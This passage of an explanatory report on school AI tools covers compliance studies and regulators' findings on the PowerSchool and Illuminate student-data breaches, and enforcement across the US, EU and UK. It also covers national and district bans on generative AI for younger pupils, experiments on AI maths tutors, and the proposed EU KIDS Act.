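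Standard contracts spare vendors from signing "one off" agreements with every district, as WSIPC, a technology cooperative for schools in Washington State, points out. Districts could also avoid repeating reviews by accepting one another's security assessments. They could review a fractions program that stores no names less strictly than a chatbot that keeps a year of conversations.

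## Are the rules obeyed and enforced?

Vendors have broken security promises that schools could not easily check, and penalties have often been small or late. Neither researchers nor regulators can say what share of schools and vendors obey the law. Researchers who study compliance usually work from outside, testing software or reading the policies that districts publish. Regulators can demand a company's internal records, but they mostly do so after a breach.

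### What the compliance studies measured

In the best-known technical study, published during the pandemic, Human Rights Watch (2022) analysed 164 education products that 49 countries had endorsed for remote lessons. It found that 146 (89%) appeared to handle data in ways that "risked or infringed" children's rights, according to KSL's *Virtual learning apps tracked, shared kids' data, online activities with advertisers*. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that these products gave children's data to 196 other companies, most of them in advertising technology. Thirty-nine of the 42 governments that built their own products produced software with similar faults.

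The 89% figure covers only products that governments had endorsed, so it is not an estimate for school software in general. Human Rights Watch also judged the products against children's rights, so a product it faulted did not necessarily break a particular law. Its investigation ran from March to August 2021, before schools had chatbots, and companies have had five years to change. But the Austrian regulator still found unlawful tracking cookies in Microsoft's school software in 2025.

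Technical tests also cannot show whether a company trains a model on chats already stored on its servers, a limit that matters more for AI tutors than for older apps. Recording what an app sends from a child's device can catch an advertising tracker, but only the company, or a regulator with power to inspect it, can find out whether stored chats are used for training.

More recent studies look at schools' own rules. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Already in Virginia’s Classrooms. The Rulebook Is Still Being Written*, searched for public AI policies in 50 of Virginia's 131 school districts, the 15 largest and 35 chosen at random. By June 2026, 19 districts had published a policy, two were writing one, and the researchers found none for the other 29. Only 2 of the 23 rural districts had a policy. More districts (27) had published guidelines, which recommend practices but are not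 binding.

Eight of the 19 districts with a policy offered teachers training on AI, compared with 3 of the 29 without one. Some of the rules would be hard to follow. Gloucester County bars AI systems from processing personally identifiable information. Read literally, this rule would exclude version A of the example tutor, which keeps an account for each pupil. A teacher there would have to ignore the rule or give up most adaptive software.

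*AI Policy in Virginia Public Schools* (Senechal, Simmons and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Metropolitan Educational Research Consortium at Virginia Commonwealth University, found a similar pattern in a smaller sample of ten districts. Six had no policy that explicitly mentioned AI, according to VCU News' *How are AI use and policy changing in schools?*. Only two covered teachers' use of AI, and most had not changed their data privacy systems to protect pupils' records from AI tools. The consortium's companion report, *AI in PK-12 Education* (Naff, Ellison and colleagues, 2026), reviews research on teaching and learning, so it contains little about compliance.

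These studies show whether a district has written rules, not whether anybody follows them. Lee and colleagues may also have missed documents that require a staff login. A district without an AI policy isn't necessarily breaking the law, because FERPA doesn't require one and Virginia's new requirement will bind school boards only after the state has issued guidance. A district might also have excellent contracts without an AI policy, or have a long policy without ever having read its vendor's terms.

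The studies are better evidence about how to get districts to act. In EdSurge's *Study* of school AI policies across the United States, legal mandates seemed to lead districts to adopt policies more reliably than advice did. But most of these policies governed pupils' conduct and largely left out purchasing.

### How an intruder copied PowerSchool's records

PowerSchool sells a database in which schools keep enrolment details, attendance and medical notes. On 28 December 2024 it received a ransom demand from someone who had been copying those records since 19 December. Two Canadian regulators have since published detailed accounts: the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Investigation into the PowerSchool Breach* (2025) and the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint Report* (2025). The intruder got in through these steps:

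1. The intruder obtained the login of a contractor who gave schools technical support. PowerSchool could not establish how.
2. The login opened PowerSource, a support website that anyone could reach over the internet. The site asked for a password but no second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.
3. PowerSource included a maintenance tool that could open individual schools' databases, wherever the remote support setting was on.
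4. An automated script copied the tables of pupils and teachers.

The password had ten characters, but the American standard that PowerSchool said it followed calls for at least 15 when a password is the only protection. If the intruder stole the password rather than guessed it, a longer one would not have helped, but requiring a second proof of identity probably would have.

PowerSchool and its customers disagree about the remote support setting. The company told the Alberta commissioner that the setting switched itself off 30 days after installation unless a school turned it back on. Some school boards said they had not known the setting existed. The commissioner thought it highly likely that remote access had been on by default, and held that even 30 days of open access was too long.

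PowerSchool had a SOC 2 Type II report and a recent penetration test, the kinds of evidence that districts rely on in security reviews, but neither covered PowerSource, the support system that was breached. PowerSchool said that its certification under ISO 27001, an international security standard, did cover PowerSource, but this did not prevent the breach. Districts should therefore ask which systems an audit covered, including whether it covered those used by the vendor's support staff.

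Estimates of the size of the PowerSchool breach differ. The Record's *Texas sues PowerSchool for breach exposing the data of students and teachers* gives 62.4 million students and 9.5 million teachers, at about 6,500 of PowerSchool's 18,000 customers. Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026) gives a total of nearly 50 million people in 4,700 districts. About 5.2 million of the people affected were Canadians.

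Some of the data should already have been deleted. One Alberta school division ended its contract in 2021, and PowerSchool confirmed in July 2022 that it had decommissioned the division's database, but the database was still online when the intruder copied it. The commissioner found that PowerSchool had broken its agreement and that neither side had dealt properly with deletion when the contract ended. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the breach reached far beyond current pupils and teachers, according to the provincial privacy commissioner's *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001*.

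PowerSchool told schools about the breach on 7 January, ten days after the ransom demand, although its contracts in Alberta promised notice within 72 hours when an outsider gained access. The company argued that the 72 hours started only once it had confirmed whose data the intruder had taken. The commissioner rejected this argument because the contracts did not say that. An American district would have a weaker complaint under the current National Data Privacy Agreement, because its 72 hours start at confirmation.

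### The criminal, state and civil cases

The intruder was Matthew Lane, a 19-year-old college student in Massachusetts, who had demanded $2.85 million in Bitcoin. He pleaded guilty, and a court sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $14.1 million in restitution, K-12 Dive reported. PowerSchool had paid a ransom to have the data deleted but had no way of checking that it was, and in May 2025 someone used the same data to demand money from school boards in Toronto and neighbouring Peel.

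Texas sued PowerSchool over the records of more than 880,000 children and teachers in the state. The Texas Attorney General alleges that the company misled schools by advertising "state-of-the-art protections". The claim rests on state laws against deceptive trade practices and identity theft, not on a law about schools.

Families and teachers have also sued. They cannot sue for FERPA violations, so their lawyers rely on general duties such as the duty to take reasonable care. A federal court in California took over more than fifty class actions and on 18 March 2026 let key claims proceed, including negligence and breach of fiduciary duty, according to *In re PowerSchool Holdings Customer Security Breach Litigation*, a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the plaintiffs' law firms.

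School districts are suing too, and the cases also target companies other than PowerSchool. The plaintiffs allege that PowerSchool's owner, the investment firm Bain Capital, directed it to move security work to contractors abroad, and that this required tools that let contractors bypass schools' consent. Bain largely failed to get the claims dismissed (Bloomberg Law, *Bain Struggles to Dismiss PowerSchool User Data Breach Claims*, 2026). A week later, the judge also let several claims proceed against Movate, a contractor. The judge found these claims legally sound enough to continue, but the plaintiffs still have to prove them.

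The civil cases could cost PowerSchool more than any regulator has so far. A court award or settlement of $10 for each of 50 million people would total $500 million.

### What the Canadian regulators found about schools

Both commissioners held the schools responsible as well as the company. The breach affected more than 700,000 people in Alberta, where 33 school bodies reported it. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta found that most of these bodies lacked adequate policies for protecting data and supervising vendors. Four did not answer the investigators' questions.

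PowerSchool's contracts with the schools promised access controls, risk assessments, staff training and outside audits. The commissioner thought these measures would have met the legal standard if the company had carried them out, so the contracts were not the main problem. The schools had reasonably relied on these promises but remained accountable when PowerSchool broke them. Alberta's law counts a contractor as the school's "employee", a label PowerSchool objected to.

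The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario investigated 20 school boards and the education ministry after a breach at PowerSchool affected about 3.86 million people in the province. Some of their agreements with PowerSchool lacked reasonable privacy and security terms, and the institutions did not regularly check whether the company was meeting its obligations under them. Some had also collected sensitive information they did not need or kept records far too long, which gave the intruder more to steal. The commissioner told them to insist on seeing the yearly audits and to use their contractual powers if PowerSchool refused. They had six months to prove that they had complied or report their progress, according to Hicks Morley's *School Board Update* (2025).

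The advice on oversight was not new. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC concludes investigation into school board’s use of cloud-based data service* describes an earlier case in which York Region's school board had a sound contract with the maker of an attendance product but had not done enough to check the company's security. York Region was also one of the 20 boards in the PowerSchool case. The earlier finding evidently did not lead every board to check its other suppliers.

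### Illuminate Education: more than four years from breach to final order

Illuminate Education, a Wisconsin company, sells schools software that stores students' records. In late December 2021 a hacker entered its databases with the login of an employee who had left three and a half years earlier. The FTC alleged that the hacker accessed the data of 10.1 million students, including addresses, dates of birth and health information.

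The alleged failures were basic. Another company had warned Illuminate in January 2020 that its network had many weaknesses, and Illuminate did not adequately fix them. Its contracts promised to encrypt pupils' data, but it stored data in plain text until at least January 2022. After data was stolen, it waited nearly two years to notify some districts, whose schools had more than 380,000 students, and families who had not been told of the theft could not watch for misuse of their children's data.

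The attorneys general of California, Connecticut and New York acted first, announcing a settlement with Illuminate on 6 November 2025, according to Ahn, Olsen and Garcia (2026) in *Lessons From EdTech Provider's Data Breach Settlements*. Illuminate agreed to pay the states $5.1 million, protect its backup databases and remind districts to review the data it stores for them. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that this was the California justice department's first enforcement action under SOPIPA, and the first under Connecticut's student data law.

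The FTC proposed its own order the following month and finalised it on 5 June 2026. Illuminate must delete data it does not need, publish a retention schedule and run a full security programme. After public comments, the FTC added a ban on collecting unnecessary data, a change that EPIC credits partly to its own proposals (*FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education*, 2026). According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the company will also need periodic outside assessments for ten years, and its head of security must certify its compliance each year.

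The federal order against Illuminate includes no fine. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, although it can for breaking COPPA, as it did with Edmodo. If Illuminate breaks the order, it could be fined up to $51,744 per violation. A company like Illuminate therefore has a much stronger financial reason to obey the FTC after a breach than before.

### Enforcement in the US, the EU and the UK

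| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act against a vendor? | The FTC and state attorneys general | National data protection authorities | The ICO |
| Who can act against a school? | The Department of Education under FERPA, and some state authorities | The same data protection authorities | The ICO |
| Can families sue over their data? | Not under FERPA, but sometimes under state law or for negligence | Yes, for damages under the GDPR | Yes, for damages under the UK GDPR |
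| Highest fines | More than $50,000 for each violation of COPPA or an FTC order | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| What happened in school cases | Edmodo's $6 million penalty, suspended, and Illuminate's $5.1 million payment to three states | Bans and orders in Denmark, an order in Austria and a fine of about €20,000 in Iceland | Mostly reprimands for public bodies |

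European regulators have the larger legal powers but have used them cautiously against schools. The GDPR lets each country decide whether its public authorities can be fined. Orders can still have more effect than fines, as they did with Google in Denmark.

Audits in the UK have been useful but limited. In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited the Department for Education and made 139 recommendations, more than 60% of them urgent or high priority. Two years later it reprimanded the department for letting a screening company use a database of up to 28 million young people's learning records to check ages for gambling firms. The ICO said it would have fined a private company more than £10 million, but a fine on the department would only have moved public money. In 2024 the ICO reprimanded a school in Essex for introducing facial recognition in its canteen without first assessing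 the risks.

Companies in Britain may not be treated as leniently. In March 2025 the ICO fined Advanced Computer Software, a health service supplier, £3.07 million after attackers got in through an account that didn't require a second proof of identity, the same weakness as at PowerSchool. The fine was about £39 for each of the 79,404 people affected. Illuminate's payment to the three states was about 50 cents for each of the 10.1 million students in the FTC's complaint, although many of them lived in other states. South Korea's fine on Daekyo was about $3 per person.

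A few cases cannot show how often each regulator acts, since a country may have few known cases because its schools are careful or because its regulator is inattentive. But California took more than a decade to bring its first case under SOPIPA, and a vendor could reasonably have concluded in that time that nobody was checking.

### Weak regulators or understaffed schools?

One view is that vendors cut corners because regulators are slow and fines are small. Illuminate's case fits this view well. The company received a clear warning almost two years before the hacker got in, but fixing the weaknesses would have cost money immediately, while any penalty was distant and uncertain. More staff in the school districts it served would not have changed those incentives, because the warning went to Illuminate, not to the districts.

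School boards in Alberta argued, by contrast, that the law requires more than they can do, and four of them described their limits to the commissioner. One said it had neither the technical capacity nor the legal authority to inspect a vendor's systems. Another said that large boards could report data to the province only through PowerSchool, so they could not credibly threaten to leave it. The commissioner largely accepted these points, noting that PowerSchool was worth more than $5 billion and that schools generally lack the skills to assess a vendor's security. Virginia's rural districts, very few of which have AI policies, may lack the same skills.

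Understaffing does not excuse every failure. Even without a security expert, a board can delete the records of pupils who left long ago, stop collecting details it never uses, and write down whom to call after a breach. The first two steps would not have kept the intruder out of PowerSchool, but they would have left less data to steal. A board could also have switched off remote support if someone had told it that the setting was on.

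A qualified inspector could have quickly found the most important flaw, a support website protected only by a password. Thirty-three boards should not each have to hire an inspector to examine the same product. The Alberta commissioner recommended that the provincial government buy software for schools, or fund a body to evaluate products and monitor vendors throughout their contracts. Such a body would resemble Australia's shared assessment scheme, and it seems better than larger fines or more staff in every district.

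Central evaluation still needs a regulator to enforce it, because a vendor can pass an inspection and later drop a safeguard. For an AI tutor, an inspector should check who can open pupils' chats through the support system, whether deleted chats are actually erased, and what data the model company keeps. These checks matter because a stolen enrolment table reveals a child's address and perhaps an allergy, but a year of stolen chats could also reveal what she told the tutor when she thought nobody else was reading.

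## Why have some governments barred younger pupils from using generative AI?

Most of the laws discussed so far let schools use AI tutors on certain conditions. Since June 2026, Norway, Denmark, New York City and Los Angeles have gone further, telling or advising schools to keep some or all pupils off generative AI. They worry less about privacy than that children who can ask a chatbot for answers may never learn to read, write or calculate well. Experiments partly support this worry for teenagers who use an ordinary chatbot, but few have tested the younger children whom most of these measures affect.

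| Place | Pupils covered | What is restricted | Length | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Grades 1 to 7, about ages 6 to 13 | Generative AI, with limited exceptions | Open-ended | National recommendations |
| Denmark | Pupils below grade 7, up to about age 13 | Generative AI in schoolwork | Open-ended | National guidelines |
| New York City | From classes for two-year-olds to eighth grade, about age 14 | Software in which pupils use generative AI | The 2026–27 school year | School district policy |
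| Los Angeles | All pupils | Generative AI on the district's devices | The 2026–27 school year | School district moratorium |
| Italy | Children under 14 | Any AI, unless a parent consents | Open-ended | Statute |

### Norway and Denmark

Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre announced Norway's restrictions on 19 June 2026. The government only asked its education directorate to issue national recommendations, although the headline of South China Morning Post's *Norway enacts near AI ban for junior school pupils* (2026) suggests a new law. Digi.no's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen* sets out what the recommendations must contain. Schools should generally give pupils in grades 1 to 7 no access to AI. In grades 8 to 10 they may introduce it gradually, once teachers have learned enough to teach with it. Older pupils should learn to use it well, to prepare for work and further study.

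Pupils who need AI-based tools for particular reasons will keep them. The education minister, Kari Nessa Nordtun, said good AI could help with language teaching and lessons adapted to individual children, and asked the directorate to examine both.

In 2024 the education directorate, Utdanningsdirektoratet, left the decision to the bodies that run schools, mainly municipalities, in *Alderstilpasset bruk av KI*. A municipality that ignores the new recommendations would face political pressure but would not break a statute on AI. The government still relies on local rules in other cases. In August, Nordtun asked municipalities and schools to ban AI glasses in their own codes of conduct (Digi.no, *Kunnskapsministeren ber skoler forby KI-briller*, 2026). The government was readier to legislate on books. On the day of the AI announcement, Støre proposed a legal guarantee that pupils would have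 printed teaching materials (Elster, *Støre vil ha KI ut av barneskolen*, 2026).

In Norway, the demand for national guidelines began as part of a campaign against cheating. A parliamentary motion, recorded in Stortinget's *Innst. 268 S (2025–2026)*, proposed secure browsers for written assessments, different exams and clear guidelines suited to pupils' ages. Parliament unanimously adopted the request for guidelines in May. Cheating is a weak reason to restrict the youngest pupils, because Norwegian primary schools don't give grades. The government instead stressed basic skills.

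Denmark followed on 25 November 2026 with guidelines that pupils should start using generative AI for schoolwork in grade 7 at the earliest, and only where it helps them learn the subject. They should learn about the technology from grade 4. B.T.'s *Minister* (2026) stresses that this is not a general ban. Denmark's earlier recommendations, described by Eurydice, the EU's education information network, were more open. They advised schools to use generative AI only when it suited their educational aims, and to discuss with pupils when and how they could use it in each subject.

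### New York and Los Angeles try again

Both American districts had restricted chatbots before. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, shortly after its release, and New York blocked it on school devices and networks the following month. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland did the same (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). The blocks did not cover pupils' own phones or home computers. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, had changed his mind, arguing that the first reaction had overlooked how the technology could help pupils and teachers, and that pupils would need to understand it for work. By August, Los Angeles was considering looser rules too.

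In March 2026 New York City proposed guidelines that would have left most decisions about pupils' use of generative AI to individual teachers. Parents objected strongly, and the chancellor, Kamar Samuels, conceded that the draft had "missed the mark". On 2 September the city announced a one-year moratorium instead. It covers nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the total (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). The city also banned companion chatbots in every grade.

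The policy in New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* restricts only generative AI. An 11-year-old may not use version A of the example tutor if a language model writes its replies. She may still use adaptive practice software that chooses exercises and shows human-written hints, though the city recommends no more than 30 or 45 minutes of individual screen time a day, depending on her grade. Staff may use approved AI tools to plan lessons but not to grade pupils or decide their placement. This seems to rule out version B for pupils of every age, because its report informs grades.

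Pupils with disabilities may still use any assistive technology listed in their individual support plans, and pupils learning English may still use other tools they need. Older pupils on career courses such as computer science may also use AI under supervision.

Up to 50,000 high school pupils can join one of five pilots. The one closest to version A uses Edia, a maths tutor that guides pupils step by step and prompts them to explain their reasoning. Pupils may use it for 20 minutes a week in class, but not for homework. The other pilots cover close reading, practice on texts that teachers choose, small AI applications for particular assignments, and semester-long projects. Every high school pupil must also take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and its risks.

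Los Angeles announced its own moratorium later the same day, which surprised even some district officials. It covers all of the district's estimated 378,000 pupils, so a 17-year-old in Los Angeles has less access at school than one in a New York pilot. But it applies only to the district's devices, which again leaves out phones. *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (Walker, 2026) reports that school board candidates in Chicago were meanwhile signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium.

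The new restrictions may be harder to reverse than those of 2022 and 2023. Parents and teachers have since organised in both cities, and Mills Rodrigo expects them to oppose any effort to relax the rules.

### Is Italy's law a ban?

Stan (2026), in *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did*, counted two such bans in Europe by September 2026. If the second is Italy's Law 132 of 2025, it is not a ban, because the law allows children under 14 to use AI with a parent's consent. The law also requires a parent's consent for any processing of the child's data that results from that use. From 14, children can consent to the data processing themselves if they receive information they can understand.

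The law is not specific to schools or generative AI. Read literally, it would require an Italian school to get parental consent before an 11-year-old used version A, or even adaptive software without a chatbot. The GDPR alone would not require this, because a state school can rely on its public task instead. Italian parents therefore get a choice that Norwegian parents don't, though their consent does not affect how well the tutor teaches.

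### What the experiment in Turkey found

The most useful experiment on this question compared two versions of an AI maths tutor. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Nearly a thousand pupils in grades 9 to 11 at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on problems, and then they took an exam without books or computers. The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three ways of practising:

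- with only their notes and textbook
- with a chatbot much like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time
- with a tutor built on the same model, which had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints and not answers

During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only books, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the book group, while the tutor group did about as well as the book group.

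Many pupils had used the ordinary chatbot to get answers, and they did not realise that they had learned less. The tutor's hints largely prevented this harm, which supports England's standard that a product should not give a full solution before the pupil has tried. But the tutor did not improve exam results either, even though pupils' practice scores were much better. Practice scores would therefore be poor evidence for a company to use in advertising version A. The tutor's estimate of a child's mastery could also be misleading unless it accounts for the help she received.

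The experiment covered only a few sessions at one school, with a 2023 model that often got the maths wrong. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but that would also make copying its answers more rewarding.

### Trials that found gains

Other trials have found that AI can help pupils learn, usually when someone has designed the teaching around it:

- **Harvard, 2025.** Greg Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with a class in which students discussed and solved problems. The 194 physics students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The researchers had written the tutor's questions and step-by-step solutions themselves.
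- **Nigeria, 2025.** A World Bank team studied pupils in their first year of senior secondary school who used Microsoft Copilot in a six-week after-school programme, with teachers guiding them. They scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the control group, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The control group had no extra lessons, however, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching time.
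- **Britain, 2025.** Google DeepMind and the education company Eedi tested a tutor whose messages human tutors checked before pupils saw them. Its pupils solved 66% of problems on the next topic, against 61% for pupils with human tutors alone. Only 165 pupils took part, and the companies were testing their own technology.

None of these trials shows what happens when a pupil uses a chatbot alone for a whole school year. The Harvard students had chosen a demanding course and had good reason to do the work, but a bored 14-year-old might look for the fastest way to finish.

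The European Commission's September 2026 evidence review, *Friend or foe?*, attributes the mixed results to how pupils use the technology. In experiments, pupils who engaged with its output and added their own understanding tended to learn more, while those who accepted the output mechanically could learn less. According to the review, PISA 2025, the OECD's latest international survey of 15-year-olds, confirmed this pattern. PISA provides weaker evidence on this point than an experiment would, because it observes pupils at a single point in time. Copying from a chatbot may lower pupils' results, but pupils who already struggle may also be more likely to copy.

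Two surveys give different impressions of how common copying is. In Denmark, 44% of pupils surveyed in grades 6 and 8 used AI for schoolwork, in class or at home. Of those users, 70% said they had it explain something, 68% used it to get ideas, and 23% (about 10% of all pupils surveyed) used it to get answers without doing the work. In an American poll that Walker cites, 55% of teachers said pupils mostly used AI as a shortcut. Neither survey measured learning. Pupils have a reason to understate their copying, and teachers may notice a pupil who hands in a chatbot's essay more readily than one who asked it to explain a word.

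### Do the findings apply to younger children?

The pupils in the Turkish experiment were mostly aged 14 to 17, those in the Nigerian trial were in senior secondary school, those in the British trial were in secondary school, and the Harvard students were adults. Norway's restrictions mainly concern children under 13, and New York's start with two-year-olds. These studies therefore provide little direct evidence about most of the children the restrictions affect.

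Nordtun argues that the youngest pupils lack the knowledge, critical thinking and self-control to use AI well. This is plausible, since a child who cannot yet add fractions would struggle to spot a wrong answer, and if 16-year-olds in Turkey copied when they should have practised, 10-year-olds may well do the same. But it does not follow that a tutor that withholds answers would harm them. Such a tutor did not lower the Turkish pupils' exam results. Younger children might gain more from immediate hints, or might find them harder to follow.

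The Norwegian government also pointed to falling results in international tests, and said that one in four Norwegian pupils reads below the OECD's minimum for further study and work. Chatbots cannot have caused that fall, because the latest results available when the government announced the recommendations came from tests taken in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The fall may still be a reason for caution, since weak readers are closer to falling below the minimum. The Next Web's *Norway is banning generative AI in elementary schools starting this autumn* says it was unclear whether pupils used AI enough to cause measurable harm. In a 2025 survey, 65% of Norwegian primary school heads said their pupils used it, but that could include schools where one class tried a chatbot once.

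New York's moratorium will do little to fill this gap. The city promises to spend the year studying the technology, but all its pilots are in high schools, so they cannot show how an 11-year-old learns with a tutor. The city's advisory group of parents, teachers and experts must report in April 2027. By then, a pupil who has used Edia for 20 minutes a week since September will have spent less than ten hours with it. The city describes its evaluation plan as "limited". It could learn more by randomly choosing some sixth-grade classes to use a tutor that gives hints, then testing all the pupils without the tutor several months later.

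### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction can argue that companies should show that AI benefits young children before schools give it to them. This argument does not require proof that AI harms children. Parents in the American movement object that schools are experimenting on their children, and one called today's pupils "the guinea pig generation". Haimson's New York petition, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, also cites concerns about privacy, creativity and the environment. Nordtun does not want to repeat with AI what she sees as Norway's mistake of uncritically giving digital devices to its youngest pupils.

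Introducing chatbots too early may also do more harm than introducing them too late. A child who first uses a chatbot at 13 can probably learn to use it in a few weeks, because companies design these products to be easy. A child who reaches 13 without reading fluently will struggle in every subject. This is a strong argument against giving young children open-ended chatbots in class. It is a weaker argument against a narrow tutor that makes them do the work, since delaying help with fractions could also leave a child behind in maths.

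New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, compared AI with cooking, saying that a six-year-old is too young to use a stove safely but a 16-year-old is mature enough to learn (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference*, 2026). The comparison supports age limits, but it also suggests allowing supervised use, since many ten-year-olds cook with an adult beside them. China's guide takes this approach to open-ended generation in primary schools. A teacher with 28 pupils can't sit with each one, so supervised use in class may have to mean the teacher putting the chatbot on a shared screen.

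Barring younger pupils from using generative AI also avoids some of the privacy problems that other laws are meant to manage. A school that gives pupils no chatbot has no chats for an intruder to steal or a vendor to train on, and a small school doesn't have to assess a product it cannot understand.

### Access, disability and use at home

Some of the children who might benefit most from AI are also the easiest to overlook when governments ban it. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, told Walker that technology had many benefits for pupils with special needs and those learning English. Norway and New York both make exceptions for such pupils, but only if adults recognise the need. In New York, a support team decides whether a pupil with a disability needs assistive technology. A child with undiagnosed dyslexia has no such team, and her parents may not know how to ask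 for one. The leader of Utdanningsforbundet, Norway's largest teachers' union, welcomed clearer national guidelines but called removing access for all primary pupils very intrusive.

A school ban also removes only the AI tools the school could have controlled, because pupils can still use others at home. Children whose parents can pay for a good AI tutor, or sit with them while they use one, keep that help. Others may use a free chatbot alone, without the protection of their school's contract or California's AB 1159. That chatbot is also likely to resemble the version that lowered exam results in Turkey more than the one that gave hints.

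This is the best objection to a complete ban, but it assumes that pupils would use the school's tutor instead of the chatbot at home, when they might use both. A teacher can reduce the harm from home use without supplying any AI, for example by having pupils write essays in class and testing them without devices. Teachers in Denmark have reason to try this, since 84% of eighth-grade teachers there worry that some pupils use AI to cheat.

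Bans will be difficult to enforce even at school. Walker notes that Google's Gemini can appear when a pupil searches on a school laptop. Pupils in a district that bans generative AI could therefore still see it when they search for something ordinary, such as the causes of the First World War.

### What the EU KIDS Act would change

The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. It would regulate digital services children use, wherever they use them, so it concerns the home more than the classroom. The European Parliament and the Council must still agree on it.

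The age limits in the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* apply to certain social networks and video-sharing platforms. Children under 13 would not be able to open accounts, and those aged 13 and 14 could have only limited ones through a parent's account, according to LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. The limits would not stop an 11-year-old from using a chatbot, although a chatbot company may set its own minimum age.

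Very large platforms that offer AI companions or chatbots to people under 18 would also have to show that their services are safe by design, check users' ages in a way that protects privacy, and submit new products to an independent auditor. The proposal would ban infinite scrolling, "reward tricks" and notifications during sleeping hours. The Commission would aim to finish investigations within 90 days, and fines could reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue. Agustín Reyna, the director of BEUC, warned that age checks would raise privacy problems of their own.

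In its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, welcomes the decision to cover both AI companions and general chatbots. It argues that existing EU law does not adequately address emotional dependency or harmful replies to a child in crisis. It wants the protections clearly defined and independently verified, and most of its recommendations concern Article 14 and the provisions that set its scope.

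These duties would probably not apply to Version A. Its maker has far fewer than the 45 million monthly EU users that existing EU law requires for a very large platform, and a fractions tutor is neither a companion nor a general chatbot. A general chatbot that a school licenses from a large company is more likely to be covered, but the duties would fall on the company, and the school would still have to decide which pupils may use it.

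If lawmakers extended the rules to smaller companies, they would need to define the banned features carefully. The proposal would prohibit feeds that recommend content by profiling the user, but an adaptive tutor also profiles a child to choose what she sees next. A ban on reward tricks could also affect the badge that version A awards for finishing a unit, which England's standards allow.

The proposal targets services that keep children online too long or expose them to harm. None of the design rules LaCasse lists would stop a chatbot from doing an 11-year-old's fractions homework.
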